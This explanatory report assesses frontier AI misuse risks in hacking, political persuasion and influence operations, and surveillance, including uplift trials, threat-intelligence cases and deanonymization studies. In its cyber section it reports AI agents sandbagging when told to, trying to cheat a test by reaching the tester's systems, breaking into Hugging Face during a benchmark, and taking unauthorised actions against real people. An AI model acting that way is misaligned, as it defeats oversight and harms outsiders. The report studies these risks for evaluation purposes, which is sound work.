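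OpenAI's specialists tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. To find out what it could do by itself, they could supervise but not offer knowledge, ideas or direction. Astra received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it had a complete attack on the browser. The specialists then noticed that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

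Because OpenAI's specialists were not allowed to advise the model, this is a good test of autonomy but a poor simulation of an attack by a skilled human. A skilled attacker would direct the model to promising parts of the program and stop it from wasting time, so a state hacking team with the same model could reasonably expect to do better than OpenAI's specialists did.

### Trials with people

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person, so AISI commissioned an uplift trial from RAND, a research organisation. In the trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), 157 people attempted three chains of attack tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the others worked without AI.

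Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with the attack itself. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

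A trial this small can produce a null result even if AI made a difference. Suppose half the participants were novices, divided evenly between the groups, and 30% of them finished without AI and 48% with it. With about 40 novices in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The trial would have needed about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

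Competitions attract more people but don't randomly assign them to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of 958 human teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's result for novices. But teams that chose to set up AI agents may already have been more motivated or skilled, so the 27-point gap may not all be uplift.

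The RAND trial's main weakness was that it was out of date by the time its results came out in May 2026. Its participants had used chatbots, but people were by then using agents that could operate a computer themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Technically trained people had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours.

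This second study had no new participants or control group, and the testers stepped in when a program froze. One model also benefited from changes that an earlier model had left on the target. But the difference from the first study is far too large for these problems to explain. An assessor who relied on that trial alone in June 2026 would have concluded that novices gained little from AI, which had stopped being true several months earlier.

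### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for hacking capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts, and it published no scores. OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra had reached that level, but it strengthened its protections because of the doubt.

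One success can prove that a model can do something, but one failure is only weak evidence that it can't. Suppose a model can take over a certain network in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success, and at $85 per attempt would spend $8,500. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

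A model can also fail a test for reasons other than inability. The tester may have stopped too early, used poor tools, or set an impossible task, as AISI once did by misconfiguring a hacking test. The model may refuse the task, as happened to many of RAND's participants. It might also underperform on purpose because it suspects a test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, though this doesn't show that it does so unprompted. A working attack is usually enough to show that a model has an ability, since it can't produce one by pretending, but to rule an ability out, a tester has to show that each of these other explanations is unlikely.

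A test result is normally a lower bound on what attackers may get from the model on the same task, because they can spend more, try more often, build better tools and add their own expertise. Developers also improve their models after testing. Epoch AI found that part of the argument over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 arose because some testers had used an early version. People can keep finding better ways to use open-weight models for years.

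Test scores can overstate what an attacker could do, for two reasons. First, testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, as OpenAI did for its highest scores, so an attacker using the public version may get much less. Second, a score can exceed the model's real ability if the model saw the test material in training or cheated. When AISI accidentally set an impossible test, the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also taking a test, ExploitGym. OpenAI now keeps that test offline and has a second model check that each attack used the intended flaw.

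Such precautions protect people outside the test as well as the accuracy of the score. In another incident, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, which it had tested with several models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Giving models more freedom to get their best performance also increases the harm a test can do, so permissive tests need stronger isolation.

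### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. It didn't specify whether Astra met the condition about zero-day exploits or the one about novel attacks, but its summary closely follows the wording of the zero-day condition.

| Threshold wording | What OpenAI reported | What remained a matter of inference |
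|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system through unknown flaws | Very little, if the account is accurate |
| "of all severity levels" | Several flaws, most without a stated severity | Whether they covered the full range |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Two hardened targets described in detail, plus successes against other software | Whether this amounts to "many", and how well protected the other software was |
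| "without human intervention" | Specialists supervised but gave no technical advice | Whether asking Astra to adapt its browser attack counts as intervention |

OpenAI's plain-language summary is looser than the threshold. It says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow guidance on some steps, and it leaves out the severity levels.

Astra seems able to attack many kinds of system. Irregular saw it find zero-days in databases, browsers and phones, and in Sandbox Bench it beat ten of 22 targets, nearly all of them through previously unknown flaws. There is less evidence about hardened systems. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reported two successes against targets it called hardened. Both can be true because there is no agreed standard for "hardened", and neither company described its targets' defences in enough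 detail to compare them.

Evidence that Astra can plan and carry out novel attacks, the other route to Critical, is even weaker. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten long scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but benchmark environments are planned in advance, and OpenAI did not show that any of Astra's strategies were new. Astra was also barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 52% on Irregular's evasion tests compared with Sol's 51%. A model that gets caught half the time could still do great damage, but it would struggle to sustain a long campaign against a watchful victim.

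OpenAI was probably right to apply the label. It had working attacks on two important products, and waiting until Astra had broken into "many" more would have delayed the protections that the threshold is meant to trigger. But the public evidence supports "at or near Critical" better than it supports the claim that Astra met the full definition.

Outsiders could check only some of this. They had no figures on 7 August. On 1 September OpenAI published a perfect ExploitBench score, which it already suspected of contamination, and short descriptions of the two attacks. The system card followed two days later with the hours, the working conditions and the fact that Astra's first browser attack had worked only on a less protected version. The announcement says that Astra combined several flaws to take control of the operating system, whereas the card says it used one. Outsiders can't tell which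 is correct, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

Some of the benchmarks are public, so other researchers can repeat those tests if they can get the same model. Most can't, because OpenAI's published scores come from a version with special access for security work, not the one ordinary customers use. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system so that attackers couldn't look for the flaws before the makers had fixed them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but once the fixes are out, OpenAI could identify the flaws and let the makers confirm how serious they were. Even before then, it could let a trusted tester check its full records of the browser and operating-system attacks, as Anthropic did for ExploitBench when it gave the benchmark's designers its full results and transcripts to verify.

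## Mass manipulation: persuasion and influence operations

Testing whether a model could manipulate a population is usually harder than testing whether it can break into a network, because manipulation depends on three things that people often treat as one. Persuasiveness is how much a message or conversation changes the mind of someone who pays attention to it. Reach is how many people pay attention. Concealment is whether the source of the message is hidden from them.

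A very persuasive message can do little harm if it reaches few people. For example, a chatbot that persuaded one in ten of its 2,000 users would change 200 minds, while an advertisement that persuaded only one in 200 of its million viewers would change 5,000. An assessor who measures persuasiveness but not reach therefore can't estimate how many people a message will influence.

Hiding the source of a message wrongs its audience even if nobody changes their mind, because it takes away defences against the message. Voters who know that a foreign government paid for an article can discount it, and the government's opponents can answer it. Concealment also protects the people responsible from bans and prosecution. But it doesn't necessarily make the message more convincing, and it can restrict the message's content.

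### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most experiments have measured persuasiveness, which is the easiest of the three to study. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

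The average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The most persuasive combination of methods would move them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Changes made after the main training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Another method was to train a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. An actor with modest computing resources could therefore build a model as persuasive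 as a leading company's model from the year before, without any of that company's safeguards.

Personal data made surprisingly little difference. Giving the model a participant's opinions, demographic details or political leanings added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The millions of voter records behind the Malaysian election platform may have helped its operators choose whom to contact, but this evidence suggests they would have done little to make the arguments more persuasive.

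The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Many of the extra claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation and got nearly 30% of them wrong. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a large model to make things up produced more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of packing a conversation with claims, and a propagandist has no reason to mind them.

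People's opinions of famous politicians may be harder to change than their opinions on policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses a companion study of real elections, in which chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. Smithsonian Magazine reports that about six minutes with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

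### AI against professional persuaders

None of this shows uplift, because a campaign could hire people to do the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text with an AI model or a human, without being told which.

The human persuaders were skilled and motivated. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows the average shift on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

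| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

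The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The experiment may exaggerate the AI's advantage over a real campaign, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Human persuaders might also do better by phone or face to face.

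In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence. Donations of real money are better evidence than ratings on a scale, but giving away a few pence is very different from changing a vote.

Advertisements are another useful baseline because campaigns usually use them to reach voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

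AI that was only as persuasive as people would still provide uplift if it were cheaper. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, and a typical conversation about policy took 14 minutes. Each conversation therefore cost about £33, most of which a chatbot would save.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, a larger share of the original effect, between 36% and 42%, remained after one month. Fading matters less to someone trying to swing a vote in the next few days than to someone trying to change a country's politics over the long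 term.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 American voters used an ordinary version of it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

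The open conversation raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. The estimated effect of the eight weeks of covert argument was one point, which is too uncertain to rule out zero. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The 21-point figure looks larger than anything in the British experiments mainly because it counts how many people supported a proposal. On the five-point scale participants used, the average shift was about half a point, equivalent to 12 points out of 100. The two research teams therefore found similar effects from open persuasion, and the new finding is that little of that effect remained in ordinary use.

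This was partly because many people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never did. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

But the people who never received the argument explain less of the gap than that figure suggests. Adjusting for them only doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also weak. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. An assistant that has to avoid suspicion can't deliver the dense, fact-filled case that works best. People whose habits gave it more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people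 whose habits gave it the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more than that group did.

The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which also favoured it. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening for persuasion in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole group. These participants also behaved differently from the others, so timing may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that a survey a month later would have found a smaller gap between the open and covert effects.

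People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that secretly steered its users more strongly would risk losing them.

The experiment models someone who controls a popular chatbot and quietly changes its instructions. It is good evidence that such a person could not easily reverse a population's opinions. It is much weaker evidence about a stranger with a fake account, who lacks a loyal user but can choose the topic and start the conversation. Velez and colleagues also warn that small effects can decide a close election. If a chatbot had ten million voters among its users, a true effect of one percentage point would amount to 100,000 people.

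### Testing for manipulation rather than persuasion

Persuasion is not wrong in itself, and a public health campaign would welcome a 13-point shift. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) therefore separates rational persuasion, which offers reasons people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

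Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. Others talked with a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards. The researchers recorded both changes of opinion and actions, including signing a petition and staking part of a bonus on an investment plan.

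In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when only given the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. A test that only counted manipulative tactics would have ranked the version told to use them as far more dangerous, even though it had no measurable extra influence.

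The results also varied by topic. The model got more people to sign petitions and to put bonus money into the investment plan. With supplements, it changed some opinions but didn't significantly affect what people did. The gentler version was even worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences people already had. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a developer that tests only on Britons and Americans can't assume its findings apply to its other users.

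The baseline is one weakness of this design, because comparing the model with cards shows only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. An assessor of misuse would also want to know how the model compares with a human manipulator. The stakes were also low, since the researchers could not ethically do real harm and used invented funds and supplements. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that behaviour in the laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

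Google uses these tests on its models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk.

### How far real operations spread

Real influence operations provide evidence about reach that experiments do not. Anthropic described nine operations in September 2026 and rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its starting point. The scale has six categories, ranging from Category One, where content stays within a single community on one platform, to the top of the scale, where operations win broad public attention or affect policy.

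| Operation | Main activity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 posts disguised as spontaneous comments | One |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist; AI-generated spokespeople | Two |
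| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and disguised official messages | Three |
| Bangladeshi fake-news producer | Invented stories for videos aimed at rural viewers | Three |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts and a front charity | Three |
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a local radio station | Four |

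The Kenyan operator decided what to say before using AI. The model turned talking points and hashtags into posts that praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, or claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator also used this method to advertise shops. Anthropic found that the posts never spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

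The French agency rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On one day in September 2025, its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency also designed its articles to improve the sites' search rankings. If that worked, people might find the articles long after publication, so early readership could understate their eventual reach.

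In Malaysia, the operators' control panel let them choose how many artificial views each politician's account should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. The panel's figures ran into the millions for another official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. The company selling the platform had an incentive to display large numbers, and it may also have misled its customers.

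Only one of these operations reached Category Four, and it did so through Radio Lengo Songo, a station that was already on the air. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner say the Wagner mercenary group set up the station in 2017. AI wrote scripts, news items and the scoring sheets used to decide which staff to dismiss, but the operation got its listeners from the station. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. It did not rate the ninth case, in which people used Claude to edit material for Russian state outlets. One post that it could trace had about 2,000 views.

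A difference of one category between these cases probably means little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos, and it put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because of a very similar finding. The Iranian opposition network had its own television and radio outlets, like the Russians in Bangui, but is rated two categories below them.

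The ratings also cover only operations that a developer interrupted, several of them before they could build an audience. Operations that run on other companies' models, or that nobody catches, might spread further.

The scale also measures spread rather than influence, and some operations target very few people. The operation linked to the Emirates prepared testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, written so that neither mentioned the country. Persuading a dozen diplomats might have mattered more than getting a million views, but Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony had any effect.

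### Swarms of AI personas

Some researchers warn about "swarms", large groups of AI personas that each have their own character and memory but work together towards a goal. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to spot because they repeated the same text. Convincing personas needed people to run them, which limited their number. A swarm would remove that limit, and its members could join communities, hold individual conversations, learn which arguments work and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view.

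Parts of this already exist. In the Iranian opposition case, a shared AI agent read about 8,400 of an activist's posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The agent kept its instructions in long-term memory, so nobody had to direct each session, though a human committee still approved the output. The Chinese dating-app studio ran far more personas, but for profit rather than political influence.

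Sceptics reply that producing personas was never the hardest part. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) themselves point out that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. People have limited attention and firm existing views, and AI doesn't obviously change either. Platforms can also demand proof of identity. In Anthropic's cases, operators could produce unlimited content, but most of it drew little or no genuine response.

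The dating apps support this reply more than they support the warning. Their personas had 25,000 people to talk to because those people had joined a dating service. A political swarm has to find its audience, and few people seek out political arguments. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

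On present evidence the sceptics are right about the usual bottleneck, but their argument has two gaps. First, a swarm might work without winning arguments, by making people believe that everyone around them already agrees. None of the experiments described here tested that. Second, an actor can exploit trust that someone else has built. The activist's contacts already listened to him, so impersonating him avoided the problem of finding an audience. An assessor should worry less about how many personas an actor can create than about whether the actor can get into groups where people already listen to each other.

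### What a useful evaluation would measure

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning by cost, and count both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Adding how long the effect lasts gives a simple formula:

cost per person moved = total cost ÷ (people contacted × share who engage × share who change their minds × share who stay changed)

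For example, an operation might spend $10,000 to contact 100,000 people. If 2% of them have a real conversation and 10% of those change their minds, it has persuaded 200 people at $50 each. If only 15% of those people stay persuaded, the cost rises to about $333 for each of the remaining 30. A model that was twice as persuasive would halve that cost. Getting 10% of people to talk instead of 2% would cut it from $333 to about $67.

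The persuasion experiments above measure well the share of people who change their minds, but they give almost no information about the share who engage. To estimate engagement, a tester could let people use a mock social network or messaging app for several weeks and record how many answer a persona, how long they stay in the conversation and how many report it. The covert chatbot experiment shows that such a test is possible and that experts can badly mispredict the result. Its designers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but far fewer did.

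The test should contact participants again after a month or more, and at the time that matters to the actor, such as polling day. It should include an action that requires participants to give up something, such as money or time, because opinions and behaviour can differ, as they did over food supplements. Results should report both how far participants moved on an agreement scale and how many changed sides, because someone can move a point without changing sides.

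Any of these numbers needs a human comparison. The best one gives experienced campaigners the same budget as the AI and lets them use prepared text, advertisements and ordinary software. Giving both sides the same number of conversations, as the British experiments roughly did, shows who argues better but leaves out AI's main economic advantage, its ability to hold far more conversations for the same money. A third group, made up of campaigners working with AI, would represent most real operations, since people still chose the messages in nearly all of Anthropic's cases.

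Testers should also tell some participants who is behind the messages and compare them with participants who don't know, to measure how concealment affects persuasion. The only direct comparison here suggests that hidden persuasion is weaker, though it is easy to assume the opposite.

### Testing before release or monitoring after it

Ethics committees will not approve a secret campaign on real voters, so some of this evidence can only come from actual misuse, which supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release. No test could have shown that a model's scripts would be broadcast on the radio in Bangui. Monitoring can also start before a campaign does. Anthropic's investigators saw operators writing target lists, staff contracts and propaganda manuals, often before a social media platform had anything to remove.

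But the companies can't track content after it leaves their systems, and catching one account may not stop its owner. The Bangladeshi producer rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. This is a good argument for sharing information, but it also suggests that repeat offenders can easily switch to another supplier.

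A more basic limitation of monitoring is that it reveals what people write with a model, but not whether readers believe it. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the estimated effect of a hundredfold increase in training compute, and monitoring accounts could not have revealed that difference. An experiment with a few thousand people before a major release could. It could also measure how often a model makes false claims when it argues, and whether it manipulates people without being asked. Google DeepMind's studies show that a large developer can run such experiments.

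A company's monitoring also cannot protect users from the company itself. If the company secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, someone outside has to look for the change. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that put the same questions to a chatbot over time and check whether its answers become more political. Auditors can look for covert persuasion this way because it has to appear in the chatbot's text.

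OpenAI is probably right that monitoring deserves more effort than testing, because most operations are limited by their ability to reach people, and monitoring addresses that more directly. Developers should still test, since testing costs little compared with training a model. A developer that relies mainly on monitoring should also publish enough for outsiders to judge it, including how many operations it found, how long each had been running, how far each had spread, and how many it learned of only because someone else noticed.

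## Surveillance: identifying, profiling and tracking people

Governments have long collected more information about people than anyone could read. Phone companies log every call and social networks publish millions of posts a day, but someone had to read the material, match records to individuals and decide who deserved attention. One of the Iranian units in Anthropic's September 2026 cases analysed 155,216 tweets. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 430 hours to read them, or nearly eleven working weeks.

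The cost of that labour protected most people, regardless of the law. A security service with a hundred analysts had to choose its targets carefully, and an ordinary person with a pseudonym and some unpopular opinions was rarely worth investigating. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection "practical obscurity". A skilled investigator could often overcome it for one target, but doing so for everyone was too expensive.

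AI can reduce the labour of building a surveillance system, reading what it collects, linking scattered records to one person, and choosing whom to watch. Researchers have measured linking better than the other three. Most of the evidence about those three comes from operations that Anthropic interrupted, so it shows what people attempted more clearly than how well they succeeded.

### Building the system

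A single consultant in Bamako built Lakana 360, Mali's nationwide phone-monitoring platform, using Claude for most of the engineering. The platform gathers call records, text messages and voice calls. According to Anthropic, its features include recognising a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption, inferring secret meetings and matching individuals against the national biometric registry. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so people on whom the system compiles dossiers could face serious consequences.

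Claude wrote software for the platform but did not analyse anyone's calls, so a test that asked a model to profile people would have missed its contribution to the largest system in the report. Safeguards missed similar work in Iran, where Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with many requests for surveillance software.

The uplift from AI is hard to estimate because governments can also buy surveillance platforms from commercial vendors. Mali's case should be compared with the price and delivery time of a purchased system, but Anthropic gives neither. Although the case is good evidence that one person can now do the engineering, it is weak evidence that Mali would have had no such platform without AI.

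The Iranian cases suggest that bad government software can also limit surveillance. Two units with links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies supplied data to a central case-management system called Arman. Each file held a person's national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action". The units shared no code or staff, yet both used Claude to get around the same technical and usability problems with the system. One built a new web interface for it, and the other built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks. Coding assistants are good at fixing such problems, so they can help a state that has plenty of data but whose officers find its database hard to use.

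### Reading the material

Anthropic's report claims that a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit once had many teams of analysts and had shrunk to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study more cautiously describes one operator running what was probably a collection desk, with four streams of work. It does not say how large the earlier teams were or how good the new reports were.

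People probably checked very little, since one operator producing 2,000 investigations in a month of 160 working hours would have less than five minutes for each. Claude filled in templates with birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, and the operator told it to write from "China's standpoint". The unit also collected floor plans of religious buildings.

Its targets ranged from senior Catholic clergy to private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. One would expect this range once files become easy to compile, since an office that can compile only 50 will choose the most prominent people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The range of targets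 is consistent with Klein's claim if states are watching the same communities as before but now include less prominent members. Outsiders cannot confirm this without records of whom the office watched before it had AI.

In one case, Claude did not save much labor. A contractor who probably worked for Chinese government clients used it to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into official briefings, each scored for political sensitivity. One person could read that many articles in a morning. The benefit was probably a daily report in the right format and vocabulary, which is useful to a bureaucracy but does not bring many more people under observation.

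All of this comes from one company describing its own users, so outside evidence is valuable. The best outside evidence concerns S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product, using a brochure that reporters had found in leaked Colombian military files. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account, apparently connected with S2T, that was building a very similar product. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and received each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. The system sorted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, military and young, and wrote briefings in formal Arabic.

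The brochure shows that vendors were offering this kind of product before today's models existed, so AI did not create the demand. The 2026 account shows a general-purpose model doing the classification, but Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage, and nobody has published how often the classifications were right.

### Linking identities

Lermen and colleagues measured how accurately language models could connect a pseudonymous account to a real person, or to another account belonging to the same person. They reported recall and precision for each test. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly identified. Precision is the share of its answers that were right, excluding cases where it declined to answer.

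| Task | People tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person behind an account on Hacker News, a technology forum, by searching the web | 338 users | 67% | 90% |
| Name scientists from partly redacted interviews | 33 scientists | 27% | 82% |
| Find a known person's Hacker News account among 89,000 | 987 people | 45% | 99% |
| Link one person's posts in different film forums | 9,781 Reddit users | 2.8% | 99% |
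| Link one person's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 users, among 10,000 candidates | About a third | 99% |

An older method, designed to match film ratings, achieved 0.1% recall on the third task and 0% on the fourth. It needs structured data, while a language model can work from ordinary comments.

The 67% figure is almost certainly too high for people who are trying to hide. The researchers needed to be able to check the system's answers, so they chose users who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the names and links. These users had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. The film test gives a better idea of how much identification depends on what people reveal. At 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten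 or more.

The interviews were the most realistic material because the scientists had expected the redactions to protect them. The system named 11 of the 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those answers to be right. They checked the answers by hand, so the true number could be a little different. In the other 22 cases the model refused or gave no answer, and a model without the same safeguards might have identified some of those people.

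Each attempt in the web-search tests cost between $1 and $4, and 226 of the 338 attempts were correct, so each correct identification cost between $1.50 and $6. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. They do not claim that the models find anything a skilled investigator would miss, so the uplift lies in the lower cost. That saving would matter far more to someone trying to identify 10,000 people than to a police force with one suspect.

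Larger populations make the task only modestly harder. At 90% precision, recall for the known people fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% for a million candidates, but nobody has tested this.

Inferring a person's traits is easier than identifying the person. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Staab and colleagues in which models inferred location, occupation and income from people's writing with high accuracy. They also cite AutoProfiler, a system of cooperating AI agents that extracted sensitive attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy. The more traits a profile combines, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. If each of six traits is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, about 47% of profiles will have at least one trait wrong.

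There is less public evidence on using AI to locate people. Anthropic tests whether its models can locate people from fragments of information and reports consistent progress on these simulated tasks, but its threat report gives no scores. The same report describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who used Claude to locate particular Uyghur businesses in Syria. A user linked to Iran compiled a list of American naval personnel from the captions of public military photographs. The second case didn't require recognising places in images, because the captions already gave the names. A test that uses only images without captions could therefore underestimate what an actor can learn from real photographs.

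Developers will find linking difficult to block. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting it because each request looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts, which would also hinder people who run open-weight models.

### Choosing whom to watch

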